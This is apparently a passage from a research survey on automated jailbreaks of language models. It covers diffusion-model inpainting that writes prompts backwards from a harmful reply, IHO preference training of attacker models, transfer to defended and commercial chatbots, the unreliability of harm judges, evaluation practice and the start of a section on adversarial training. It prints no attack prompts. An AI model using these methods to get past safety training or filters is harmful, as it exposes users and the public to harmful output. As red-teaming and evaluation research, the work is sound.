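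If one instead treats the 1,686 suffixes as a sample from the distribution of everything GCG might produce, the generator could be close to that distribution and still write new strings. Nobody can estimate how close it is from 1,686 examples without strong further assumptions, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ suffixes of 20 tokens.

The bound also applies to a single suffix, whereas SALSA's reported results are for up to 100. With N independent draws, the success rates can differ by up to N times the distance. To guarantee a result within ten points of the training list's success at 100 suffixes, the distance would have to be 0.001 or less, so at most one suffix in 1,000 could be new. The comparison with random draws on GPT-4o is therefore much better evidence than the bound, even though its 13-point gain may be partly chance.

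## Diffusion models that generate the prompt from the response, 2025 to 2026

AmpleGCG, VERA and Jailbreak-R1 were all trained to write working prompts, using either earlier attacks or a target's replies. Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, used a diffusion language model trained with neither. They gave it the opening of a reply that complies with a harmful request, and it generated prompts that such a reply might follow.

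Finding a prompt that produces a given response is an inverse problem. A chatbot defines p(y | x), the probability of a response y given a prompt x. The attacker knows which response they want, so they want to sample prompts from p(x | y). VERA approximates this distribution by training a new attacker model for every request.

An ordinary language model can score any proposed prompt, but it has no direct way to propose good ones, because it writes from left to right and must choose the prompt's first word before it reaches the response. Much of the work in GCG and PAIR is meant to get around this limitation. In 2023, Pfau and colleagues trained a reverse language model that generates inputs from outputs. Lüdke and colleagues needed no special training, because diffusion language models can already fill in text in any order.

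### Filling in a question from its answer

A masked diffusion language model is trained on passages with a random share of their tokens masked, and it learns to predict those tokens from the ones on both sides. To generate new text, it starts with every position masked, predicts all the tokens, keeps the predictions with the highest confidence and predicts the rest again. Because the masked tokens can be anywhere, the model can also fill in the beginning of a text whose end is fixed, which researchers call inpainting.

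Suppose the fixed response is "Eight minutes, then cool it in cold water." The user puts seven masked positions in front of it and runs the model, which might fill them in like this:

1. `___ ___ ___ ___ ___ ___ egg`
2. `How long ___ ___ boil ___ egg`
3. `How long should I boil an egg`

The word "egg" comes first because few other things need eight minutes and then cold water. Another run might produce a line from a recipe instead of a question.

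For the paint shop's chatbot, the fixed response could be "The clear sky is blue." Many kinds of text can lead to that sentence, including direct questions, answer keys and language exercises. The chatbot refuses direct questions, but the attacker can send it a batch of sampled prompts, hoping it answers one that isn't a direct question.

*Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) introduced LLaDA, an open-weight diffusion model that several of these attacks use. The paper also includes a harmless test of working backwards, in which each model received a line from a poem and had to supply the next line or the previous one.

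| Model | Next line | Previous line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.9% | 38.0% |
| LLaDA 8B | 48.8% | 42.4% |

LLaDA was only slightly better than Qwen2.5 at supplying the previous line and much worse at supplying the next, but its score depended far less on the direction. *DiffER* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that diffusion models too can learn a relation in one direction and fail to use it in the other. This matters less to an attacker than to most users, because an attacker can sample many prompts and needs only one that works.

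### The overlap argument

Lüdke and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why a modest number of samples could be enough. Let S be the set of prompts that work on the target, meaning that the target's replies reach an average harmfulness score of at least τ. Let α be the chance that a prompt from the surrogate belongs to S. The chance that at least one of N independent samples works is then

1 − (1 − α)^N,

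the same formula as for repeated attempts. Here α measures the overlap between the prompts that the surrogate writes and the prompts that work. For random strings of tokens the overlap is practically zero, which is why GCG has to search.

The attacker has never queried the target, so why should the overlap be large? The answer Lüdke and colleagues give is that both models learned from similar text. If a certain kind of prompt often comes before a certain kind of response on the web, the surrogate will tend to write such prompts and the target will tend to continue them in the same way. Their argument treats both models as approximations of q, the distribution of natural text, and makes two assumptions:

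- **Surrogate fidelity.** For the chosen response y*, the surrogate's distribution over prompts is close to the natural one: TV(q(x | y*), p_θ(x | y*)) ≤ ε₁.
- **Target fidelity.** For every prompt x, the target's distribution over responses is close to the natural one: TV(q(y | x), P_f(y | x)) ≤ ε₂.

TV is the total variation distance, as in SALSA's bound.

The proof takes two steps. Harmfulness scores lie between 0 and 1, so a prompt's average score on the target can be at most ε₂ lower than its average score in natural text. Any prompt that scores at least τ + ε₂ in natural text must therefore score at least τ on the target. Let A be the share of such prompts among those that naturally come before y*. The surrogate writes them with a probability of at least A − ε₁, so

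chance of success ≥ 1 − (1 − (A − ε₁))^N,

provided that A is at least ε₁.

For example, let τ be 0.5 and ε₂ be 0.1, and suppose that 5% of the natural prompts score at least 0.6. If ε₁ is 0.03, at least 2% of the surrogate's prompts work on the target, and an attacker who sends 100 of them has at least an 87% chance that one or more will work. If ε₁ is 0.05, the bound is zero however many prompts the attacker sends.

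Lüdke and colleagues argue that both distances should be small, though they don't measure them directly. They reason that training a language model reduces its KL divergence from natural text, and that a small KL divergence implies a small total variation distance. But training reduces the divergence averaged over all text. Harmful responses are rare, so a model can make large errors on them without raising that average much.

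### Whether safety training breaks the argument

The second assumption looks false for safety-trained models, which are the ones an attacker cares about. On the web, a harmful question is sometimes followed by an answer. A safety-trained model refuses almost every time, so for that prompt the distance between the two distributions is close to 1. Since the assumption covers every prompt, one such prompt brings ε₂ close to 1. No prompt can then score as high as τ + ε₂, so A is zero and the guarantee disappears.

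Lüdke and colleagues reply that their framework still applies when safety training changes the set of working prompts. Safety training shrinks the set, which lowers α, and the framework describes how quickly the surrogate finds the prompts that remain. They point out that the success rate after N samples is an estimate of α. In their experiments, attacks on robust models needed more samples but still succeeded. They add that adversarial training on prompts sampled from a diffusion model makes inpainting much less successful, as their analysis predicts.

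The reply is reasonable, but it narrows the original claim. The formula 1 − (1 − α)^N holds for any target if α is the true overlap, so it needs neither fidelity assumption. Without target fidelity, however, the theory gives no reason to expect α to be large on a safety-trained model, and only experiments can show that α is large.

A narrower assumption could restore some of the guarantee. The proof uses target fidelity only for prompts that would score well in natural text, and the target only has to behave naturally on a reasonable share of these that safety training has missed. For example, the paint shop's chatbot may refuse every direct question about colours but still complete the answer key to a quiz much as any other model would.

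### Data-specific and model-specific prompts

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, turned the idea of a shared region into definitions. Take all natural text in which the response is harmful, and let q̃(x) be the probability that the prompt in such a text is x. A prompt is data-specific if q̃(x) is high. Let p̃₁, p̃₂ and so on be the corresponding quantities for individual models. Because developers train their models on much of the same data,

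q̃(x) ≈ p̃₁(x) ≈ p̃₂(x) ≈ …,

and a data-specific prompt should tend to work on many of them. A model-specific prompt has a low q̃(x) but a higher p̃₁(x). It exploits something about one model that the data does not explain, so there is little reason for it to transfer.

For the paint shop's chatbot, a quiz answer key is data-specific because such keys often name colours. A garbled string that makes one chatbot say "blue" is model-specific. The definitions set no cut-off, so the difference is one of degree. They also depend on how common a prompt is, so a very unusual prompt would not count as data-specific even if it worked on every model.

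The distinction may explain why GCG suffixes failed to transfer between two sizes of Llama 2. If the suffixes were model-specific, shared training data would not have helped them transfer. Angell and colleagues linked transfer to similar internal representations, which is also compatible with this explanation, since models that learn from similar text may come to represent it in similar ways.

Hu and colleagues tested the idea by attacking Llama 3 8B and trying the prompts on five other models, two of which had extra training against attacks. Inpainted prompts transferred much better than those from GCG or Best-of-N and were more varied. Lüdke and colleagues cite the fluency of inpainted prompts as further evidence that they are data-specific. This evidence is weaker, because AdvPrompter's suffixes were also readable but succeeded on only 4% of requests to GPT-4o.

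### What inpainting achieved without training

In the current version of their study, Lüdke and colleagues generated 2,000 prompts for each of the 100 JailbreakBench requests. Their surrogate was LLaDA-MoE, a diffusion model without instruction tuning, the training that turns a language model into an assistant. They used the StrongREJECT judge, which scores replies from 0 to 1, and counted any score above 0.5 as a success.

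Inpainting and Best-of-N, given the same number of attempts, both succeeded on every request to three ordinary open-weight models. Their results differed on three versions of Llama 3 8B with extra protection. One had circuit breakers. Another had latent adversarial training (LAT), in which researchers disturb a model's internal activations while teaching it to stay safe. The third, MixAT, was trained on a mixture of text attacks and small changes to its embeddings.

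| Source of prompts | LAT | Circuit breakers | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffixes from Llama 3 8B | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Best-of-N | 6% | 77% | 2% |
| Paraphrases by Llama 3 8B | 34% | 28% | 12% |
| Paraphrases by an uncensored Llama 3 8B | 59% | 41% | 20% |
| Inpainting | 98% | 100% | 88% |

The paraphrases are the most informative comparison because they were also ordinary sentences and also numbered 2,000 per request. Inpainting did far better, so its success does not come only from sending many readable versions of a request.

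The paraphrasing models had to preserve the request, but an inpainted prompt doesn't have to repeat it, so some inpainted prompts may ask for something milder. The choice of judge also matters. With HarmBench's judge, inpainting's success rate was 82% on LAT, 91% on circuit breakers and only 45% on MixAT. Best-of-N came close to inpainting on circuit breakers, reaching 85% with the same judge.

Lüdke and colleagues also attacked the August 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-5, set to the least reasoning the interface allowed. With 100 attempts per request, inpainting succeeded on 53% of requests, Best-of-N on 13% and GCG suffixes from Llama 3 8B on 4%. If all requests were equally hard, 53% would imply that about 0.75% of the inpainted prompts worked, but they probably differed in difficulty here too.

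The first version of the study also reported 53% on GPT-5, but it used a different surrogate, and other researchers later found a bug in the code that generated the attacks. The 53% in the current version may therefore come from the original run. Correcting the bug does not seem to have weakened the attack on open-weight models, where success rates are at least as high as in the first version.

The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) concludes that any new attack based on diffusion models has to show an advantage over inpainting, because this baseline is "now nearly free". The attacker does no training and can reuse the same prompts against many targets, but inpainting can still take many queries. Sending a monitored service 2,000 suspicious prompts for one request is a considerable risk.

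Feedback from the target did not reduce that number. Lüdke and colleagues tried choosing among partly completed prompts by the probability that the target would give the desired response, but with the same resources, this worked no better than generating more prompts without guidance. Other diffusion attacks may need fewer samples. In *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries*, Dumitrescu, Lek and colleagues (2026) reported a 74.3% success rate on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite after 20 generation runs per request.

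### Better surrogates and worse ones

If surrogate fidelity matters, a diffusion model that has learned natural text more accurately should be a better attacker. Lüdke and colleagues compared three surrogates that had trained on very different amounts of text:

| Surrogate | Training tokens | LAT | Circuit breakers | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream | 0.58 trillion | 3% | 39% | 5% |
| LLaDA | 2.3 trillion | 96% | 98% | 80% |
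| LLaDA-MoE | 20 trillion | 98% | 100% | 88% |

On all three targets, attack success rises with the amount of pretraining, but the largest jump has another possible cause. Dream's developers converted it to diffusion from an ordinary left-to-right model, which Lüdke and colleagues think reduced its ability to work backwards. In the cleaner comparison, LLaDA-MoE was trained on nearly nine times as much text as LLaDA but scored only two points higher on two of the targets and eight on the third, partly because LLaDA had little room to improve. These two models also differ in architecture, so the evidence for an effect of pretraining is suggestive at best. If the effect is real, iLLaDA, the stronger diffusion model described in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026), should make a better attacker than the original LLaDA.

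By contrast, Lüdke and colleagues found that instruction tuning made diffusion models poor at generating adversarial prompts. Tuning teaches a model to predict responses from prompts, and the model apparently loses much of its ability to predict prompts from responses. This is consistent with the surrogate fidelity assumption, because a tuned model no longer represents which prompts naturally come before a response.

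Given this finding, Lüdke and colleagues recommend releasing only the instruction-tuned version of a new diffusion model, or suppressing the ability in some other way before release. This would not affect base models that are already public, and their experiments do not show whether an attacker could restore the ability with further training.

### Training a diffusion attacker on its own results

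Inpainting samples from natural text and never learns what a particular target refuses. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Black-box, Adaptive, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful, Applicable... Attacks Are All You Need*, added that missing step. The same study, under another title, supplied the comparison of PAIR at 90 and 512 queries. Their method, Indirect Harm Optimization (IHO), starts from LLaDA and trains it to write prompts whose replies get high scores from a judge. For n training requests b, the objective is to maximise

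(1/n) Σ_b E[h(b, y)],

where the attacker writes a prompt for b, the target answers with y, and the judge h gives that answer a harmfulness score between 0 and 1. The attacker cannot calculate a gradient through the target's text or through a filter, so IHO improves the objective indirectly:

1. The attacker model samples prompts for the training requests.
2. The target answers them, and the judge scores the answers.
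3. For each request, IHO pairs prompts that scored high with prompts that scored low.
4. Training makes the attacker more likely to write the preferred prompt in each pair, and the cycle starts again with the improved attacker.

The fourth step uses Direct Preference Optimization, a standard method for training chat models on people's preferences between answers. If p⁺ is the preferred prompt, p⁻ the rejected one, π the attacker and π₀ a frozen copy of the original model, the loss is

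−log σ(β [log(π(p⁺)/π₀(p⁺)) − log(π(p⁻)/π₀(p⁻))]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and β controls how strongly the loss responds to a change. Suppose that a weather quiz made the paint shop's chatbot say "blue" and a direct question did not. At the start π equals π₀, the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the quiz and halves that of the direct question, the bracket becomes log 4. With β = 1, the loss falls to 0.22.

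In part, the attacker simply learns to write coherent prompts. Limbach and colleagues report that many of the prompts rejected in the first cycle were empty or gibberish. In later cycles, the attacker's prompts increasingly drew fluent and more harmful replies.

### Results on requests the attacker had not seen

Limbach and colleagues trained a separate attacker for each target on 60 JailbreakBench requests and tested it on the other 40. The table shows success rates on these 40 with up to 512 attempts per request, counting StrongREJECT scores above 0.5 as successes. GCG used each target's weights, so it has no results for models protected by a detector. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) trains a model on small changes to its embeddings.

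| Target | GCG | AmpleGCG | Best-of-N | Jailbreak-R1 | Inpainting | IHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 93% | 20% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B with a detector | – | 12% | 82% | 90% | 88% | 97% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 3% | 5% | 55% | 68% | 85% | 100% |
| Circuit breakers and a detector | – | 0% | 33% | 53% | 68% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B with LAT | 47% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 78% | 100% |
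| Llama 2 7B with CAT | 10% | 0% | 0% | 93% | 75% | 100% |

With so many attempts and a loose threshold, IHO's success rate is at or near its maximum everywhere. The stricter threshold of 0.8 separates the attacks better. On the circuit-breaker model, IHO succeeded on 72% of the held-out requests, and no other attack exceeded 25%.

IHO trained on StrongREJECT's scores, and its lead over inpainting is sometimes smaller with HarmBench's judge, which played no part in training. With that judge, IHO succeeded on 60% of requests to the same model and inpainting on 50%, a difference of four requests. The gap was wider on the models with LAT (53% against 33%) and CAT (53% against 28%). Human readers also rejected some of the replies that StrongREJECT had counted as successes.

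The 512 attempts also exclude the queries used to train IHO's attackers. Each attacker trained for six cycles with 15,360 scored replies per cycle, or about 92,000 queries to the target. Of the other attacks, only GCG optimised its prompts on the target in advance. Limbach and colleagues used the published Jailbreak-R1 attacker without retraining it, so the table doesn't show whether IHO's training method is better or whether any attacker trained on these targets would have improved as much.

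Once trained, the attacker needs few queries per request. To reach an expected success rate of 30% at the strict threshold, IHO needed 11 samples per request, Jailbreak-R1 needed 71 and untrained inpainting needed 252. IHO therefore uses 241 fewer queries per request than inpainting, but an attacker would have to attack about 380 requests before IHO used fewer queries in total, including those for training. An attacker who trains on a surrogate sends none of the training queries to the target.

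These attacks need less computation than most earlier ones. Limbach and colleagues estimate about 89 TFLOPs for each inpainted prompt in the original set-up and 21.5 in their own, which uses shorter prompts and fewer steps. Ehghaghi and colleagues estimate that a single step of GCG takes about 183 TFLOPs.

### A commercial model behind a filter

The test closest to a real attack used GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model's interface rejects some requests for safety reasons before returning an answer. Each method had 128 attempts per request. An IHO attacker trained on another model succeeded on 92.5% of requests, compared with 85.0% for one trained on GLM-5.3-Flash itself and 27.5% for inpainting without training.

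The first figure is the most worrying for a provider, because preparing that attacker required no queries to GLM-5.3-Flash. An attacker who trains on the target must first send it many suspicious prompts, and the provider may suspend the account before training ends.

Surprisingly, the transferred attacker did better than the one trained on the target. The percentages fit a test on the 40 held-out requests. If that was the test, the attackers differ by only three requests, and the order could be chance. The filter may also have made training harder. Limbach and colleagues treated every rejected request as an empty reply, so the attacker could not learn which rejected prompts had come closest to working.

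### Why transfer weakens between strong and weak models

Limbach and colleagues also tested each trained attacker on the other targets. They averaged success over all query budgets up to the maximum and all judge thresholds from 0 to 1. On the robust models, transferred IHO attackers mostly scored above 0.70, while the other attacks scored between 0.44 and 0.64. Transfer worked best between models of similar robustness and was worse in both directions when their robustness differed greatly.

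The preference training offers an explanation. Suppose one paint shop has a lenient chatbot that answers almost any question about the sky, and another has a strict chatbot that names a colour only inside a long quiz. An attacker trained on the lenient chatbot learns to ask direct questions, because they earn the highest scores, but the strict chatbot refuses them. An attacker trained on the strict chatbot learns to write long quizzes. The lenient chatbot does not refuse these, but it may answer them more vaguely than a simple question, and the judge scores vague answers lower. Limbach and colleagues describe the second case as overestimating the weaker model's defences.

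Other studies have mostly found a loss in only one direction. PAIR's prompts transferred well from GPT-4 to Vicuna and poorly the other way. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a public competition with 464 participants and 13 models. Attacks that worked on robust models transferred widely, while those from weak models worked mainly on other weak models. The competition tested prompt injection, and participants could adapt a successful attack from one model to another, which may have made transfer look easier. It also tested individual prompts that had already succeeded, whereas IHO transfers a strategy for writing prompts. A strategy that suits a strict model can be less efficient on a lenient one even if many of its prompts still work there.

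The choice of training target also had a large effect in *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), which trained attackers to work over several conversational turns. An attacker trained on Qwen2.5 7B succeeded 90.9% of the time on that model but only 42.1% on others. One trained on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b succeeded 80.1% of the time on its own target and 72.0% on others. Training on several targets produced a more general attacker. Limbach and colleagues suggest training IHO on several targets too, so that an attacker would not have to guess how robust a closed model is before choosing a surrogate.

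## How reliable the reported success rates are

Published success rates for the same attack on the same model can differ widely. Lüdke and colleagues reported that inpainting, the diffusion attack that needs no training, succeeded on 100% of requests to Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers and 98% with latent adversarial training (LAT). In the study that introduced IHO, Limbach and colleagues reported 32% and 17% on the same two models. Both groups took their requests from JailbreakBench and used the StrongREJECT judge. Three researchers worked on both studies, so unfamiliarity with the attack can't explain the gap.

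### One attack with two sets of results

Each study also reports a result under conditions closer to the other's:

| Study | Diffusion model | Prompts per request | Score counted as success | Requests | Circuit breakers | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | LLaDA-MoE | 2,000 | above 0.5 | 100 | 100% | 98% |
| Original | LLaDA | 2,000 | above 0.5 | 100 | 98% | 96% |
| Later | LLaDA | 512 | above 0.5 | 60 | 83% | 80% |
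| Later | LLaDA | 512 | above 0.8 | 60 | 32% | 17% |

The original study also filled in each prompt in 64 steps, while the later one apparently used 75. The later study used the corrected attack code, but some of the original study's results may predate the fix.

The later study's two results come from the same replies, so the stricter threshold explains the whole drop between them, which is 51 points with circuit breakers and 63 with LAT. But the threshold's effect depends on the number of prompts. Suppose that for some request, one prompt in 1,000 draws a reply that scores above 0.8. An attacker would then get at least one such reply 40% of the time with 512 prompts and 86% of the time with 2,000. The stricter threshold would therefore probably have lowered the original study's success rates by fewer points.

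Results from a second judge also suggest that the threshold was not the only important difference. HarmBench's judge gives scores close to 0 or 1, so the choice of threshold should matter little. With that judge, inpainting scored 91% and 82% in the original study but only 50% and 33% in the later one, which used it on 40 other requests.

The choice of requests probably mattered less. Adding those 40 requests to the 60 in the table gives StrongREJECT rates of about 29% and 19% at the 0.8 threshold, close to the published 32% and 17%. Measuring how much each cause contributes to the rest of the gap would require rerunning the attack and changing one setting at a time.

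PAIR's results also differ between the two studies, even with the same judge and threshold. On the ordinary Llama 3 8B, Lüdke and colleagues reported a success rate of 25%, and Limbach and colleagues reported 68%. Lüdke's group ran one conversation of 20 rounds per request, while Limbach's ran 30 conversations of three rounds. The two groups also appear to have used different attacker models.

### Checking judges against people

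Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected human labels for 6,642 replies that StrongREJECT had scored above 0.5. The replies came from four open-weight models under five attacks, including PAIR, GCG, Best-of-N and plain repeated requests. Labellers scored each reply from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful. Only 1,437 replies, or 22%, reached that level. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless replies the wrong way round, but it also notes that low scores were the most common, which fits the counts.)

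The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these replies, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was below 60%. On replies to plain requests, HarmBench's judge was right 45% of the time when the replies came from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% when they came from a larger Gemma model. Changing the threshold did not help much. For one judge, the chance of scoring a harmful reply above a harmless one ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

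The title's comparison with a coin flip applies only to a difficult selection of replies. StrongREJECT had already removed the plain refusals, which most judges recognise easily, so accuracy over all replies would be much higher. But the remaining replies are the ones that determine an attack's success rate. The labels also can't show how many harmful replies StrongREJECT missed. Labellers assessed whether the model complied, not whether its answer was correct.

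Taking a vote among several judges does not solve the problem. Schwinn and colleagues measured agreement with a score based on the share r of judges that call a reply harmful:

agreement = 1 + r log₂ r + (1 − r) log₂(1 − r).

With four judges, the agreement score is 1 if they all agree, 0.19 if they split three to one and 0 if they split evenly. On several requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 language models as safety judges and found that apologetic wording alone could shift their preferences by up to 98%. Combining judges reduced this effect but did not remove it.

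Schwinn and colleagues also selected the 41 requests on which judges were most accurate, but this raised average accuracy only to 70%. Limiting a benchmark to easily judged requests may also leave out subtler kinds of harm.

### Why many attempts magnify judge error

A judge's precision, the share of the replies it flags that are actually harmful, depends on the target model as well as the judge. Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful replies and 1% of harmless ones. If a weak model gives harmful replies 20% of the time, about 96% of the flagged replies are harmful. If a robust model gives them 0.2% of the time, only about 15% are. A judge that is reliable on a weak model can therefore badly overstate an attack's success rate on a robust one.

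Repeated attempts make this problem worse, as with Best-of-N, because a single wrongly flagged reply counts as a success. The larger budget in the original inpainting study could therefore have produced more jailbreaks, more judge errors, or both.

Human labels make a rough correction possible. Let p be the judge's precision and K the number of replies it flags for one request. If its errors are independent, the chance that at least one flagged reply is harmful is

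1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each flagged reply independently has a probability p = 0.3 of being actually harmful, the chance of getting at least one harmful reply is 0.30 with one flagged reply and 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66, with three. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first.

Limbach and colleagues apply the formula to each request and average the results. For example, if a judge flags three replies to each of 80 out of 100 requests, the reported success rate is 80% and the corrected rate is 53%. If the judge flags only one reply to each of the 80, the corrected rate is 24%.

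In one comparison, Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each success rate by the judge's precision. Best-of-N had the highest rate before this correction and the lowest after it. This simpler correction may lower the rate too much for an attack that collects many flagged replies per request. It also doesn't undermine the original Best-of-N results, because Hughes and colleagues had read every flagged reply.

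The formula can make the corrected rate too high or too low. Suppose the judge's precision, p, is 0.1 for half the requests and 0.5 for the other half, with three flagged replies each. The true average is 0.57, but using the overall precision of 0.3 gives 0.66. If p is instead 0.3 for every request, but small samples of labels give estimates of 0.1 and 0.5 equally often, the corrected rate averages 0.57 when it should be 0.66. The judge's errors may also be linked. If it misreads every reply to a request in the same way, ten flagged replies are no better evidence than one.

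### Human ratings of IHO and SALSA

Limbach and colleagues had one of the study's authors label replies that the StrongREJECT judge had scored above 0.8, without knowing which attack or defence had produced them. Inpainting on the circuit-breaker model produced only 65 such replies, so the author labelled them all. StrongREJECT's scores gave a success rate of 36.7% (22 of 60 requests), about three times the 11.7% (7 of 60) given by the human labels.

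This was the largest overstatement they reported, but it rests on only 60 requests. With 7 successes, the human-labelled success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 22%, and nobody checked the labels against a second person's. The 36.7% also differs from the 32% in the study's main results for the same attack and model, and the paper doesn't explain why. Correction also lowered IHO's success rates, especially on the circuit-breaker model, but they remained clearly above inpainting's.

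Rajput and Subramanyam used human ratings to compare successful replies from two attacks, SALSA and AmpleGCG-Plus. Both attacks had reached 100% on Mistral 7B, so their success rates did not show which was better. Four researchers rated 20 replies from each attack on a scale from 1 to 5. The automatic judge had marked all of these replies as successes.

| Attack | Relevance | Harmfulness | Fluency |
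|---|---|---|---|
| AmpleGCG-Plus | 3.62 | 3.79 | 3.65 |
| SALSA | 4.62 | 4.26 | 4.26 |

SALSA's replies scored higher than AmpleGCG-Plus's on all three measures. The widest gap was in relevance, although the paper's text says it was in harmfulness. Each average comes from 80 ratings of only 20 replies, so a few unusual replies could change it noticeably. Raters also agreed less about the harmfulness of AmpleGCG-Plus's replies than about that of SALSA's.

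The ratings suggest that many of the replies the judge counted as successful attacks on Mistral 7B were really harmful, unlike most of the replies that Schwinn and colleagues collected. This is consistent with Mistral being easy to break, because a judge's precision tends to be higher when more of the replies it rates are harmful. But the two studies also used different judges and chose replies differently.

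The choice of judge can also change the gap between two attacks' success rates. Rajput and Subramanyam tested SALSA and Weak-to-strong, which uses two small models to steer the target's choice of words, on Llama 2 13B with a different set of requests. SALSA succeeded on 85% of requests and Weak-to-strong on 28% according to OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard model, compared with 97% and 65% according to HarmBench's judge. SALSA's lead was therefore 57 points with gpt-oss-safeguard and 32 with HarmBench's judge.

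### Attacks trained on the judge's scores

An attack that learns from a judge's scores may end up exploiting the judge's mistakes. This is a particular risk for IHO, which trains on thousands of StrongREJECT scores in each cycle. Limbach and colleagues chose StrongREJECT partly because other judges failed in obvious ways. One counted empty replies as successes, and two versions of Llama Guard gave high harmfulness scores to the gibberish that the circuit-breaker model produces. StrongREJECT gives such replies scores near zero because its scores also depend on how specific and convincing a reply is.

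IHO's smaller lead over inpainting with HarmBench's judge could be a sign of this problem, since IHO may have adapted to what StrongREJECT scores highly. On held-out requests to the ordinary Llama 3 8B, IHO led by 30 points at StrongREJECT's strict threshold but had no lead with HarmBench's judge. But the drop may also have a harmless explanation. HarmBench's scores largely don't reflect severity, so a more detailed harmful reply scores no higher, and inpainting had already reached 88% on this model, which left little room for a lead.

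Schwinn and colleagues looked for signs of the same problem in other attacks, including a version of GCG that uses a judge's scores to choose its suffixes. Human ratings of harmfulness did not steadily rise as the attacks progressed. But people rated only replies that StrongREJECT had flagged, so an attack could have improved by producing more of these replies without making each one more harmful.

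A second judge that isn't used in training is a useful safeguard, but both judges can make the same mistakes. Human labels are a stronger check if the labellers don't know which attack produced each reply.

### Comparing attacks at the same budget

Studies with different numbers of attempts can sometimes be compared without new experiments. Suppose an attacker sent m prompts for a request and k succeeded. If the attacker had sent only n of them, chosen at random, the chance of at least one success would be

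1 − C(m − k, n) / C(m, n),

where C(m, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from m. The fraction is the share of choices that miss every success.

Take m = 512, k = 5 and n = 100. To miss all five successes, each must fall among the 412 prompts left out. The chance of that is

(412/512) × (411/511) × (410/510) × (409/509) × (408/508) ≈ 0.34,

so the estimated success rate is about 0.66. Putting the observed rate of 5 in 512 into the formula for repeated attempts gives 0.63, and Limbach and colleagues show that this shortcut is too low on average. A study with several requests has to calculate the estimate for each one and then take the average.

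Lüdke and colleagues could use this method to estimate their success rate at 512 prompts from their results at 2,000. The method can't predict the success rate at a larger budget than the one tested, and it gives an estimate of zero for any request on which every attempt failed. It also assumes that the order of attempts doesn't matter, so it suits Best-of-N or a trained generator better than PAIR, whose later prompts depend on earlier replies.

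The estimate still depends on the judge's threshold. Suppose one attack gets four replies that each score 0.49, while another gets one reply at 0.51 and three at 0. With a threshold of 0.5, the first attack has a success rate of 0% and the second 100%. Limbach and colleagues also average success over all thresholds and budgets, which reverses the order by giving the first attack 0.49 and the second 0.32. Averaging removes the arbitrary cut-off, but any errors in the judge's scores remain.

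### What a fair comparison has to state

Small differences in set-up can matter as much as the choice of attack. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable versions of the software. Success ranged from 47% without a system message to 85% with a widely used default template. With nothing else changed, storing the model's weights less precisely reduced success from 77% to 71%.

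The way an attack divides its computation also affects its reported success rate. GCG usually spends less than 0.01% of its computation on generating the one reply that is scored. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* sampled several replies to each prompt that existing attacks produced. With the same total computation, this raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points and could change which models appeared safest.

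Luo and Han make comparisons fairer by giving every attack in a group the same query budget. With 36 queries per request, an attack with four templates can try each one nine times, while an attack with one template can try it 36 times. But the budgets range from 5 to 80 queries across groups, so readers can't use the success rates to rank attacks from different groups.

For others to check a comparison, a study needs to state at least:

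- the target's exact version, system message, template, randomness setting and filters;
- which requests it used, and whether the attack or the defence had trained on any of them;
- the queries and computation spent on preparation, and the number of replies scored per request;
- the judge and threshold, and whether the attack learned from that judge;
- how many flagged replies people read for each attack and target, and how many they found harmful.

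An evaluation should also report its statistical uncertainty. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes in 150 requests give a 95% interval of about 42% to 58%, and many studies use 100 requests or fewer. They propose that each benchmark include a small fixed subset for quick experiments and require the full set for main results. They acknowledge that researchers might come to accept results from the small subset as sufficient.

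## Training models to resist attacks, 2024 to 2026

Developers can use attacks as training material. In adversarial training, they attack a model, train it to refuse the prompts that worked, and then attack it again. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, write this as a min-max problem, which they take from work on image classifiers:

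min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ T(x)} L(θ; x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the model's weights, x is a request, y is the reply the model should give, and T(x) is the set of changes an attacker may make to the request. The loss L is high when the model behaves badly.

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, which for the paint shop's chatbot is to find the version of a question about the sky that is most likely to make it name a colour. The minimum outside is the developer's problem, which is to choose weights that keep the loss low even on that version. Changing the weights can change which version is worst, so the search has to be repeated throughout training.

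Searching for adversarial text during training takes a lot of compute. Mazeika and colleagues trained R2D2 to resist GCG by running GCG inside the training loop. Xhonneux and colleagues report that each adversarial suffix took 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes through the model, and that a single weight update took about 26 minutes on one GPU. R2D2 already reduced the work by improving its suffixes only at intervals.

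### Perturbing embeddings instead of words

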